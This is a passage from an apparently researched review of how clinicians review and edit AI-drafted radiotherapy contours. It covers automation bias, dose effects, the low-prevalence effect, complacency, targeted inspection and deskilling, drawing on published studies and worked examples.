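With 2 mm of positioning error and perfect contours, this part of the margin is 5 mm. A contouring error of 1 mm raises it to only 5.6 mm, but 3 mm raises it to 9 mm. Small contouring errors therefore need little extra margin. The calculation assumes that contouring errors scatter in all directions. If the software always draws the contour short in the same place and clinicians don't correct it, every millimetre of error uses up a millimetre of margin. Organs at risk usually get no margin, although many departments add one around the spinal cord.

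### Pelvic contours at UCLA

Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023), in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, measured automation bias and its effect on dose at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their software drafted contours of four organs for MRI-guided treatment of the pelvis. They compared these drafts with the existing contours of 20 past patients and with the edited contours of the first 30 patients treated after the clinic began using the software.

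To measure accuracy, three expert planners contoured 20 cases from scratch and produced a consensus. Ten of these patients had been treated before the software arrived and ten afterwards. All the figures below except the share of slices are Dice coefficients:

| | Draft against independent contour | Draft against edited contour | Slices left untouched | Clinical contour against expert consensus, before → after |
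|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 96% | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.98 | 60% | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Rectum | 0.87 | 0.98 | 68% | 0.88 → 0.85 |

Planners who edited a draft produced contours much closer to it than those drawn independently. Abdulkadir and colleagues interpret this as automation bias. But average agreement with the experts rose slightly for three of the four organs, although the increase was statistically significant only for the left femoral head. For both femoral heads, agreement also varied less between patients.

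The rectum is the exception. Its fall from 0.88 to 0.85 was not significant, but it was close to the usual threshold, based on a rough calculation from the averages and spreads. The rectum also had the worst drafts, so a pull toward the draft could plausibly have lowered accuracy there, as it seems to have done for one of the Iranian oncologists.

The effect on dose was small. These are the average differences in maximum dose between the consensus contours and the ones used in the clinic, with standard deviations:

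| | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Rectum | 0.1 ± 2.6 Gy | −0.9 ± 2.5 Gy |
| Bladder or bladder wall | −0.9 ± 4.1 Gy | 0.0 ± 0.6 Gy |

Neither average changed significantly. An experienced planner also reviewed the contours used for planning and found four deviating slices in two patients, all unlikely to affect the dose enough to matter. Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias did little harm to treatment planning.

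For the bladder and femoral heads, this is reasonable evidence that light editing was safe. The evidence is weaker for the rectum, because the maximum dose depends on the single hottest point, and a contour could be wrong elsewhere without changing it. The study also compared different patients before and after, with only ten in each group, and did not include target volumes.

### Doses with unedited contours

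In a larger experiment at Haukeland University Hospital in Norway, editing improved the contours more than it improved the doses (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025, *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*). Eleven dosimetrists contoured organs in 20 head and neck patients by hand, and ten people then edited AI drafts for the same patients. A separate dosimetrist drew the reference contours, and two colleagues and a physicist corrected them in turn.

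| | Unaided contours | Edited contours | Unedited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Dice with the reference | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Difference in maximum dose, brainstem | 2.5 ± 3.9 Gy | 2.7 ± 2.8 Gy | 3.0 ± 3.1 Gy |
| Difference in mean dose, left parotid gland | 0.2 ± 2.1 Gy | −0.6 ± 1.5 Gy | −0.5 ± 1.7 Gy |

Editing removed only about a tenth of the average difference in brainstem dose and had no useful effect for the parotid gland. Contours drawn without a draft varied the most, so the choice of dosimetrist could matter as much as whether anyone edited the draft. Median contouring time was 55 minutes by hand and 17 minutes with a draft. Søbstad and colleagues suggest that staff could review some organs quickly or not at all.

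Two of the 2,629 hand-drawn contours were in entirely the wrong place, while the AI drafts had no unexpected failures of that kind. But in some drafts the centre of the spinal cord was 3 to 4 mm off, which Søbstad and colleagues consider potentially significant when the target is close.

The doses all came from plans optimised for the reference contours, so comparing them shows how far a wrong contour would distort the dose report, but not what would have happened if planners had built the plan around that contour.

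Two Japanese studies used a similar method to check whether unedited contours changed the verdict on dose limits. Endo, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, put AI contours into the existing plans of 120 patients across six body regions. For 88% of the organs evaluated, doses and volumes stayed within 5% of the original figures. Their percentages imply 57 broken dose limits:

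- 42 appeared with both the clinicians' contours and the AI's.
- 14 appeared only with the AI's, so they were false alarms.
- One appeared only with the clinicians', so the AI contour would have hidden it.

Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) deliberately included difficult cases, such as patients with artificial hips, in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*. Their dose analysis covered 34 men with pelvic contours. The unedited drafts made five bladders and seven rectums appear to exceed dose limits that they actually met, and hid one real violation. In that patient, the software had left out the part of the rectum next to the target, which made the dose look 4.25 Gy lower than it was. Some of the researchers hold stock in the company that makes the software, though this result is unfavorable to it.

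So unedited drafts produced far more false alarms than hidden overdoses. However, the clinicians' contours had guided the original plans, and the planning software had already tried to spare the organs inside them, so there were few overdoses to hide. A plan based on Tozuka and colleagues' faulty rectum contour might have exposed the omitted part of the rectum to even more radiation.

Alty, Marshall and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the dosimetric impact of autodelineation uncertainties in prostate radiotherapy*, built plans around unedited drafts for 11 prostate patients, then measured the dose to edited versions of the same contours. Every plan was clinically acceptable. Dose varied more for the rectum and bowel than for the other organs, but small changes to how far up their contours reached removed the difference. Because the edited contours started from the drafts, they may have kept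 some of the drafts' errors. Clinicians had drawn all the targets by hand.

Huang and colleagues also made new plans for 20 prostate patients and found no significant dose differences between edited and unedited contours, but this is limited reassurance for organs near the target. The penile bulb, which the software contoured worst, had 46% of its volume above 50 Gy with edited contours and 56% with unedited ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a study of 20 patients could easily have missed a real effect of that size. They also note that their planning software predicts a typical dose from past plans, so it may respond too little to a changed contour.

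Older research found effects more often. *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* cites a review by Vinod that included 12 studies of variation in organ contours. Eight of them found statistically significant differences in organ dose, though such differences can be too small to matter to a patient.

### Patient outcomes

No published study seems to have compared outcomes between patients whose clinicians edited the AI contours and patients whose clinicians left them unedited. Such a trial would need about 2,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in tumour control from 87% to 84%.

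The closest evidence is indirect and comes from a study of 100 men with radioactive implants for prostate cancer, described in Cleveland Clinic's *Clinical Outcomes for AI vs. Physician-Drawn Contours After Prostate Brachytherapy Comparable* (2025). One AI system drew prostates with a median volume of 65 cubic centimetres, more than double the median for physicians' contours, but the choice of contour made no significant difference to the prediction of recurrence or survival.

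This study provides little evidence about whether unedited contours are safe. Staff draw these contours after the implant to check its quality, so the contours could not have affected the men's outcomes. If contours that differ twofold in volume predict outcomes equally well, perhaps neither predicts them well.

A change in Danish practice is more relevant to the outer edge of the CTV. Hansen, in *Eliminating the high-risk CTV1 margin in DAHANCA oropharyngeal radiotherapy*, cites a national comparison of outcomes before and after 2013, when Denmark reduced the distance between the visible tumour and the edge of the high-risk CTV from about 10 mm to 5 mm. Three-year local control was 84% before and 87% after (p = 0.06). Most local recurrences in both periods arose inside the CTV, where the dose was already high.

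Several millimetres at that edge may therefore matter less than a contour comparison suggests. But clinicians chose the smaller distance and applied it evenly around a tumour they had located, so this doesn't show that a draft can safely miss one side of the tumour itself. Other improvements in care over the same years could also have hidden a small loss of tumour control.

### Whether clinicians can tell which errors matter

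Clinicians seem to be poor at judging by eye how a contour change will affect dose. Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, showed four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists 54 altered target contours from 14 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The participants predicted whether each change would improve, worsen or not affect the dose to nearby organs. The researchers then compared these predictions with standardised treatment plans.

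Participants called 46% of the harmless changes "worse". Nobody called any change "better", although four of them were. They also disagreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on 55% of cases by chance, their kappa is 0.33 when they agree on 70% of cases and about 0.73 when they agree on 88%. Kappa for the pairs in this study ranged from 0.33 to 0.74.

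The 46% is a false-positive rate, and such mistakes waste time more than they endanger organs. They are still evidence against the idea that clinicians leave drafts unedited because they have worked out the dose. People with this bias would edit too much, but in routine use, staff leave many contours unedited. Staff may be following a simpler rule, such as ignoring anything far from the target. That would fit the reason staff at Imperial gave for not editing distant parts of the spinal canal.

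Software did better on this task. *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor* (Kamath, Auf der Maur and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network that predicts the dose directly from the contours, without a full treatment plan. On 54 contour variants, the network was more accurate than three oncologists and better at recognising contours that would make the dose worse. This suggests that the oncologists also mistook some harmful contours for harmless ones. *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections* describes a related test in which software ranked contours by their effect on dose better than three of four oncologists.

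The same research group built the software and ran the comparisons, and only a few clinicians took part. The task was narrower than clinical review because participants judged the dose to organs but not whether the tumour would get enough. The results are good evidence that judging dose by eye is hard, but the exact error rates may not apply to other tumours.

Part of the difficulty is that clinicians normally approve contours before the plan exists, so they have to guess where the steep dose gradients will be. But they may disagree even when they can see the dose. In *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022), three head and neck oncologists reviewed finished plans and flagged organs that could have been better spared. Of the organs flagged, 83% were flagged by only one oncologist. Three people who each flagged 16% of organs at random would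 produce the same figure.

The effect of an edit is probably easier to predict when a plan already exists. In ESTRO's 2026 abstract book, Joëlle van Aalst and colleagues simulated 6,902 local corrections to drafts for 61 head and neck patients. They trained a program to predict which corrections would change an organ's mean dose, using features such as the size of the edit, the organ's original dose and its distance from the target. Given one correction that changed the dose and one that didn't, the program would rank them correctly about 93% of the time.

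Van Aalst and colleagues found that only 16% of the corrections left the mean dose unchanged, but they counted any difference of 0.01 Gy or more as a change, a threshold far below what could matter to a patient. The share of edits with no clinical effect must be higher than 16%, though their figures don't show how much higher, or whether most edits are unnecessary.

### Distant organs, steep gradients and targets

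Light editing is easiest to justify for organs with clear edges that lie far from the target. AI drafts of these organs tend to be good, the dose around them changes slowly, and a clinician can identify them without estimating the dose. In the Norwegian study, the draft cochleas (the hearing organs) differed greatly in size from the hand-drawn ones, but this had a negligible effect on their mean dose when the target was far enough away.

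The case for leaving an AI contour unedited is much weaker where the dose falls steeply. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* reports a 4.5 Gy difference in brainstem dose between manual and automatic contours. Endo and colleagues found that for each extra gray the hottest cubic centimetre of the brainstem received according to the clinicians' contours, the AI contours showed only about 0.55 Gy more. Drafts can therefore understate the dose most in the patients whose brainstems receive the most. Endo and colleagues also cite a study of another system in which some structures' doses differed by more than 30 Gy, so an average difference near zero does not rule out a large difference for an individual patient.

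There is hardly any evidence that leaving a draft target contour unedited is safe. *Dosimetric Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Autocontouring Software, OncoStudio* comes closest. The researchers made plans for 15 men with high-risk prostate cancer using unadjusted AI contours of the seminal vesicles. The mean CTV dose was 0.6 Gy lower than with manual contours, out of a prescribed 76 Gy, and the difference was not significant. But the mean can look almost normal even when a small part of the CTV gets far too little dose.

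Reviewers in the study by Tozuka and colleagues accepted all 34 prostate drafts as starting points, although only 41% had a Dice score above 0.8 with the clinical contour. The researchers warn that this acceptance does not justify skipping editing, because an error in a target can leave part of the tumour underdosed. In the Essen study, some of the tissue that physicians left out of the CTV was underdosed even after planners added a margin.

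A target that is too large also exposes nearby organs to unnecessary radiation. *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021) used neural networks to imitate different physicians' contours after prostate surgery, and the choice of physician significantly changed the dose to nearby organs. All the doses stayed within the limits, so checking them against those limits would not have shown that a smaller target could have spared the organs more.

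A contouring error can matter in one part of an organ and not in another. A clinician can often leave a ragged contour at the upper end of the rectum if it lies well above the beams, but a 2 mm error in the front wall, right behind the prostate, may change the plan. If a department lets staff skip editing the whole rectum because edits hardly change its average dose, errors in the front wall could go uncorrected too.

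## What happens to review as AI drafts improve

As AI drafts improve, fewer contain a mistake that matters to the patient, so reviewers spend more of their time confirming contours that are already good. Better drafts will usually make patients safer, but the review itself may then add very little protection.

### How many errors review removes

An error reaches the patient only if the draft contains it and the reviewer misses it. Over many cases,

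errors that reach the patient = draft error rate × miss rate

errors that review removes = draft error rate × (1 − miss rate).

In this invented example, a software update cuts serious errors from 10 per 100 cases to 1. Reviewers now seldom find serious errors, and their miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. The middle column shows what would happen if reviewers stayed as watchful as before.

| Per 100 cases | Old drafts | New drafts, same miss rate | New drafts, higher miss rate |
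|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the drafts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Errors that reach patients | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Errors that review removes | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Patients are much safer with the new drafts, even though the reviewers have got worse. But the reviewers now remove 0.4 errors per 100 cases, down from 8. If each review takes 15 minutes, the reviewing time needed to remove one error has risen from about three hours to over 60.

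The drafts have to improve enough to outweigh the higher miss rate, though. If the update had only halved the draft errors, to 5 per 100, and the miss rate had still risen to 60%, 3 errors would get through instead of 2. A miss rate can't go above 100%, so when it starts at 20%, patients benefit from any update that removes more than four fifths of the errors, even if reviewers catch none of the rest.

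Reviewers can also make good drafts worse, as Mason and colleagues found with a few airway and heart contours at Imperial. Suppose reviewers introduce a serious error into one in every 200 sound drafts. With the old drafts, this adds about 0.45 errors per 100 cases, far fewer than the 8 they remove. With the new drafts, it adds about 0.5 while they remove only 0.4, so patients would be slightly safer if nobody edited the drafts.

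Better software may raise the miss rate without making reviewers less careful. Suppose 7 of the original 10 errors are obvious and reviewers miss 5% of these, while the other 3 are subtle and reviewers miss 55% of those. The overall miss rate is 20%. If the update eliminates all the obvious errors and two of the subtle ones, the miss rate rises to 55%, even though reviewers are just as good at spotting each kind as before. A department that saw this rise might wrongly blame its staff.

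### Searching for rare targets

The best evidence that people get worse at finding things when there are fewer to find comes from experiments on visual search. Participants look at a series of images and decide whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and participants missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

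Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. They have since found it in tasks involving driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images, including mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and calls the effect stubborn.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes of the effect: when targets are rare, people might become worse at telling them from everything else, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. Rarity had little or no effect on people's ability to tell targets from everything else. It had a very large effect on how much evidence they demanded, at 1.8 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.8 large.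 Professionals and novices didn't differ detectably.

A hypothetical reviewer at first misses 11% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 11% of sound ones. When errors become rare, she demands more evidence before flagging a draft, though her eyesight and knowledge haven't changed. She now misses 31% of bad drafts but wrongly flags only 2% of sound ones. If 10 drafts in 1,000 are bad, she misses about 3 instead of 1 and raises about 90 fewer false alarms. This could be a sensible trade if a missed error is only mildly harmful. It probably isn't sensible in contouring, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to deal with and a missed error might leave part of a tumour underdosed.

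The effect may not be as large in a radiotherapy department, for several reasons. Small studies in the meta-analysis reported bigger effects than large ones, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Early studies with radiologists had mixed results. The experiments also compared rare targets with targets that appeared in about half the images, whereas if AI drafts improved from 10% errors to 1%, both rates would count as low prevalence in this research.

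Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. In one experiment they cite, on spotting cancerous blood cells, both experts and novices became more reluctant to report a target, but only when they got this feedback. Clinicians who approve a contour rarely learn that they missed something, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

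Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous images sometimes drift the other way and start to count milder examples as targets. As drafts improved, a reviewer who did this would start correcting smaller flaws. The falling edit rates in several departments suggest that reviewers don't usually react to AI contours this way.

Lapses of attention may also be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This seems to conflict with the idea that people miss rare targets only because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Telling a reviewer that errors are more common than she thought could lead her to lower a threshold that is too high, but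 it may not help if her mind is wandering and she doesn't take in the contour.

### Complacency and the effort of checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for failures, which people do badly when failures are rare. Those people also get less practice at the task, though they need to be especially good at it when the machine fails. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, and her paper was more an argument than an experimental result.

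In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation complacency and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that both experts and novices do this, and that simple practice doesn't fix it. An oncologist who reviews contours between clinics works under roughly those conditions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites their review to support its warning that checking AI output can become "confirmation rather than scrutiny".

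People who check less may be doing so deliberately. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when they were confident in the AI. One of them began checking properly again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If obvious failures like this keep people alert, better software gives them fewer reminders to check. However, this evidence is only what a few people said about themselves.

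Fabrizio Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this kind of decision and tested it on professional recruiters. In the model that Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out, a recruiter sees a recommendation that is sometimes clear-cut and sometimes borderline. She can follow it, or she can put in the effort to find out the truth. She makes the effort only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than the cost of checking. The figures below follow from his equations if half the candidates are suitable and a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth:

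| AI recommendations that are wrong | Candidates the recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.2% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 15%, the recruiter checks so many fewer candidates that her final decisions get worse. Below 15%, the AI improves faster than her effort declines, and her decisions get better again. The model overstates the benefit of a worse AI because it assumes that a check always reveals the truth. In the Essen bladder study, the average physician edited the drafts but removed only 30% of their error. If checks work that poorly, starting from a worse draft is much less likely to lead to a better final result.

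Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide whether the candidates' maths skills were above a threshold. The applications described real people whose maths an international survey had tested, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to have no AI, an AI that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, or a perfect one. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it.

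Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI, and spent less time on each application. The evidence for an effect on accuracy is much weaker. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The last two figures don't differ significantly. Recruiters with the weaker AI did significantly better only when Dell'Acqua also took into account how confident they were in each decision.

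Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He points out that the instructions also described the two AIs differently, with "a few mistakes" for the better one and "some mistakes" for the other, so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to. He also notes that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had always followed it. Overruling it lowered their score by about ten percentage points, so arguably they were checking too much.

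This criticism carries over to contouring only where the draft is more accurate than the clinician, as it was for the junior oncologists in Bangladesh. As drafts improve, they will outperform more clinicians on ordinary cases, but those clinicians will still have information about unusual patients that the software lacks.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to check AI output costs more as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at £1, and an employer pays only for errors caught. Even if checks catch every error, the payment has to be at least £10 per error when one draft in ten is wrong, and £100 when one in a hundred is. Clinicians aren't paid per error caught, and most care whether their patients come to harm. But a department still pays for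 their time, and a manager may find it hard to justify 15 minutes per case for a check that almost never finds anything serious.

None of this research used contours. The visual search studies used letters, bags, mammograms and other images, and Dell'Acqua used job applications. Contour review differs in at least one important way, because clinicians make small edits all the time even when serious errors are rare. The editing might keep them alert, or it might make them feel they have checked a contour when they have only tidied it.

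A direct test would give some reviewers drafts with frequent planted errors and others drafts with rare ones, then compare their miss rates. This would take a lot of reviewing, because if 1% of contours contained an error, reviewers would have to check 5,000 contours to see 50 errors. Until someone runs such a test, the jump from 20% to 60% in the example above is a guess, although the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

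### Gross failures in 2,000 contours

Temple and Rowbottom provide the best figures on how rare gross failures already are, at least for one commercial system and four head and neck organs. They first compared the system's contours with carefully made manual ones for 50 patients to find the average Dice coefficient for each organ and how much it varied. They then ran the system on another 500 patients whom staff had already contoured by hand, giving 2,000 pairs of contours. They counted a pair as a possible gross failure if its Dice was more than three standard deviations below the average for that organ.

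This picked out 44 pairs. An expert reviewed each pair and judged the manual contour to be at fault in 20, leaving 24 AI failures (1.2%). Unusual anatomy accounted for 15 of the 24, streaks in the image from dental work for four, and the patient's position for three. The expert couldn't explain the other two.

| | AI failures in 500 contours | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 2 | 0.4% |
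| Jaw | 11 | 2.2% |
| Left parotid gland | 7 | 1.4% |
| Right parotid gland | 4 | 0.8% |

In one patient, the AI included a surgical metal plate in its contour of the jaw. In another, it ended the contour of a parotid gland at the level where the dental streaks began. A third patient's head was tilted about seven degrees to the side, and the brainstem contour was badly wrong.

People made gross errors about as often as the software did, and the 20 poor manual contours suggest that drawing by hand wasn't clearly safer. However, the comparison would miss any case in which both made the same error, and it relied on one expert to decide which was at fault.

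A contour also had to be very wrong to count as a gross failure. For the right parotid gland, Dice had to drop below 0.51, so a contour that overlapped the manual one by little more than half could still pass. The method would hardly ever detect a small missing piece next to the tumour. Temple and Rowbottom acknowledge that subtler errors may matter clinically and that their study doesn't cover them.

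With a gross failure rate of 1.2% per contour, a reviewer who checks full sets of organs would also find failures in more than 1.2% of patients. If 20 organs each had an independent 1.2% chance of failure, about one patient in five would have at least one bad contour. Failures probably cluster in the same unusual patients, which would lower that figure.

### Checking everyone or checking the likely failures

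Temple and Rowbottom argue that departments should eventually stop having a person inspect every AI contour of an organ at risk. Human inspectors always make some mistakes, and a person who seldom sees a gross failure may well miss one. A second or third check would make the process safer but add a lot of work to catch very few failures. They would prefer to check riskier contours more closely, and think universal inspection could end in the near future if automated quality checks were accurate enough. For any organ that a department has not routinely contoured before, they suggest tracking major corrections over the first 500 contours.

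They base their point about reviewers missing rare failures on general research on inspection. They did not measure how many of the 24 failures a reviewer would have caught.

Whether targeted checks are safer depends on how well a department can predict failures. Suppose there are 10 serious errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers who check every case miss 60% of them, so 6 get through. Now suppose reviewers check only a minority of cases, chosen by a rule, and the extra time per case means they miss only 20% of the errors in those cases. If the rule picks out 8 of the 10 errors, reviewers correct 6.4 and 3.6 get through. If it picks out only 4, reviewers correct 3.2 and 6.8 get through, which is worse than checking everything. With these miss rates, the rule has to pick out more than half the errors for targeted checks to be safer.

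In 22 of the 24 failures, something about the patient or the scan was visibly unusual, which is encouraging for a rule that selects patients for review by such features. But the expert found those causes by looking at contours that had already failed. Many patients with dental fillings or previous surgery presumably had good contours, and Temple and Rowbottom don't report how many. Without that number, we can't work out what share of patients the rule would select. If it selected most people with head and neck cancer, the department would save little.

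The main objection to ending universal inspection is that the risk may fall mostly on a small group of patients. An average failure rate of 1.2% could mean 1.2% for everyone, or it could mean 0.2% for the 95% of patients with ordinary anatomy and 20% for the 5% with unusual anatomy. The real distribution is unknown but probably closer to the second. Temple and Rowbottom suspect that the training data contained too few patients with unusual anatomy, and that such anatomy may vary too much for any training set to cover. Their sample included only one child, so it provides almost no information about failure rates in children.

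Improving the AI's average performance may therefore do little for the patients who most need a reviewer. It also makes the reviewer less likely to be alert when one of those patients' drafts comes up, because the last several hundred drafts were fine.

In breast screening, less human reading can go with better results, even when cancers are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which over 100,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and increased the cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers appearing between screening rounds were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76).

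The same review describes an experiment in which ten NHS mammogram readers looked for cancers that an AI had missed. They found a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but only 39% with the AI's help. The experiment was small and included far more AI errors than normal practice. Still, it suggests that a woman whose cancer the AI misses might have been better off had the readers worked without it, though women on average are better off when readers use AI.

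Targeted checks could help unusual patients if the department recognises them in advance and gives them more attention than they would get under universal review. For example, a metal plate is recorded in the surgical notes, and a tilted head is obvious on the scan. Patients lose out if their abnormality would only be noticed when someone looks at the contour.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to review

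So far, reviewers have been able to recognise a bad contour whenever they look properly. Bainbridge's argument implies that this ability may decline as software takes over the drawing. AI drafts give trainees less repetition, and *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence* notes that competence in radiation oncology is closely linked to repetition, supervision and the number of cases a trainee handles.

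In *Contouring in transition*, nearly half of the 163 respondents were concerned that trainees' understanding of anatomy on cross-sectional scans would suffer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Auto-Contouring on Resident Education* (Qian, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of faculty and residents (doctors in specialist training). According to Ghiam's summary in *When it Comes to AI Auto-Contouring*, the residents thought that AI contours helped them learn anatomy faster, while faculty were less convinced and worried about deskilling.

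The study also covered more than 1,500 contours of organs at risk, and residents made 97% of the edits to them before the senior doctor opened the case. Ghiam takes this as good news, because it shows that residents check and correct the drafts. But the figure is a share of the edits made, so it doesn't measure how many errors nobody corrected. Seniors may have made only 3% of the edits because residents had left little to fix, or because seniors overlooked errors in contours that already looked finished after the AI's draft and the resident's edits.

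Thompson (2025), in *Auto-Contouring in Residency*, writes from experience as a resident in Florida that some training programmes allow AI contouring freely, some prohibit it, and some make new residents contour by hand first. Thompson's own department had no rule, but colleagues recommended drawing the organs freehand for the first few plans at each new disease site and then comparing those contours with the AI's. This seems a sensible compromise, because trainees form their own opinion before seeing the draft. Thompson found it an effective way to learn but still wonders about having become too reliant on the software. The account is anecdotal and doesn't show whether residents trained one way later review contours better than those trained another.

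*Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* comes closer to measuring skill. In this randomised study of 97 radiation oncologists in low- and middle-income countries, those who used AI drafts without any previous teaching matched an expert consensus better than those who contoured by hand. The Dice coefficient was 0.10 higher for the oral cavity and 0.07 higher for the parotid gland. But everyone used AI in the follow-up cases, so we can't tell whether working with drafts had changed what the oncologists could do alone.

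The radiotherapy evidence on skill loss is therefore very limited. It consists mostly of opinions, and none of these studies measured the same clinicians' unaided contouring before and after a period of using AI. The evidence from colonoscopy is better, but the findings conflict with each other.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 such procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This is a large drop for such a short time, but the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. *Artificial Intelligence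 in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment from February 2026, also advises caution in interpreting the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

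| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for their other procedures, and that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But the doctors may have gained experience over those three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

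The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it first appears. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The Polish situation is also more relevant to radiotherapy, because a department that adopts AI contouring will normally keep it and only occasionally work without it.

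Evidence from colonoscopy may not apply well to contouring. A doctor using AI to detect polyps still steers the instrument and inspects the bowel, whereas a clinician editing an AI draft no longer draws most of the contour. The clinician loses more practice, so their skill might decline more. But they can study the draft and the scan for as long as they like, and they may not need to be able to draw a good contour quickly to recognise a bad one.

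Lost skill would matter most if the drafts suddenly got worse, for example after a faulty update or a change of scanner. In the invented department, the drafts had improved from 10 errors per 100 cases to 1 while the miss rate rose to 60%, so 0.6 errors per 100 cases reached patients. If the drafts went back to 10 errors per 100 cases and the reviewers still missed 60%, 6 would reach patients, three times as many as before the software improved. Reviewers who had only stopped paying attention might recover quickly once they saw a few bad contours, but those who had never learned to contour by hand would take much longer.

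## Editing AI drafts in other work

Outside radiotherapy, people approve AI-drafted letters to patients, clinical notes, code and legal documents, and use AI estimates to read images. Studies of this work also find that experts shift their judgments toward the AI's output and miss many of its errors. But a missing sentence in a letter is a different problem from a misplaced border on a scan, so some of the contouring findings apply to this work better than others.

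### Estimating the share of tumour cells

In the task that most closely matches contouring, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests only work if the sample contains enough tumour DNA, which for direct DNA sequencing means about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the test may miss a mutation. Because the estimate is a number, researchers can measure how much of the AI's error ends up in the pathologist's answer.

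In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate a percentage for each of 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

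The researchers then fitted an equation to the results:

estimate with AI = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

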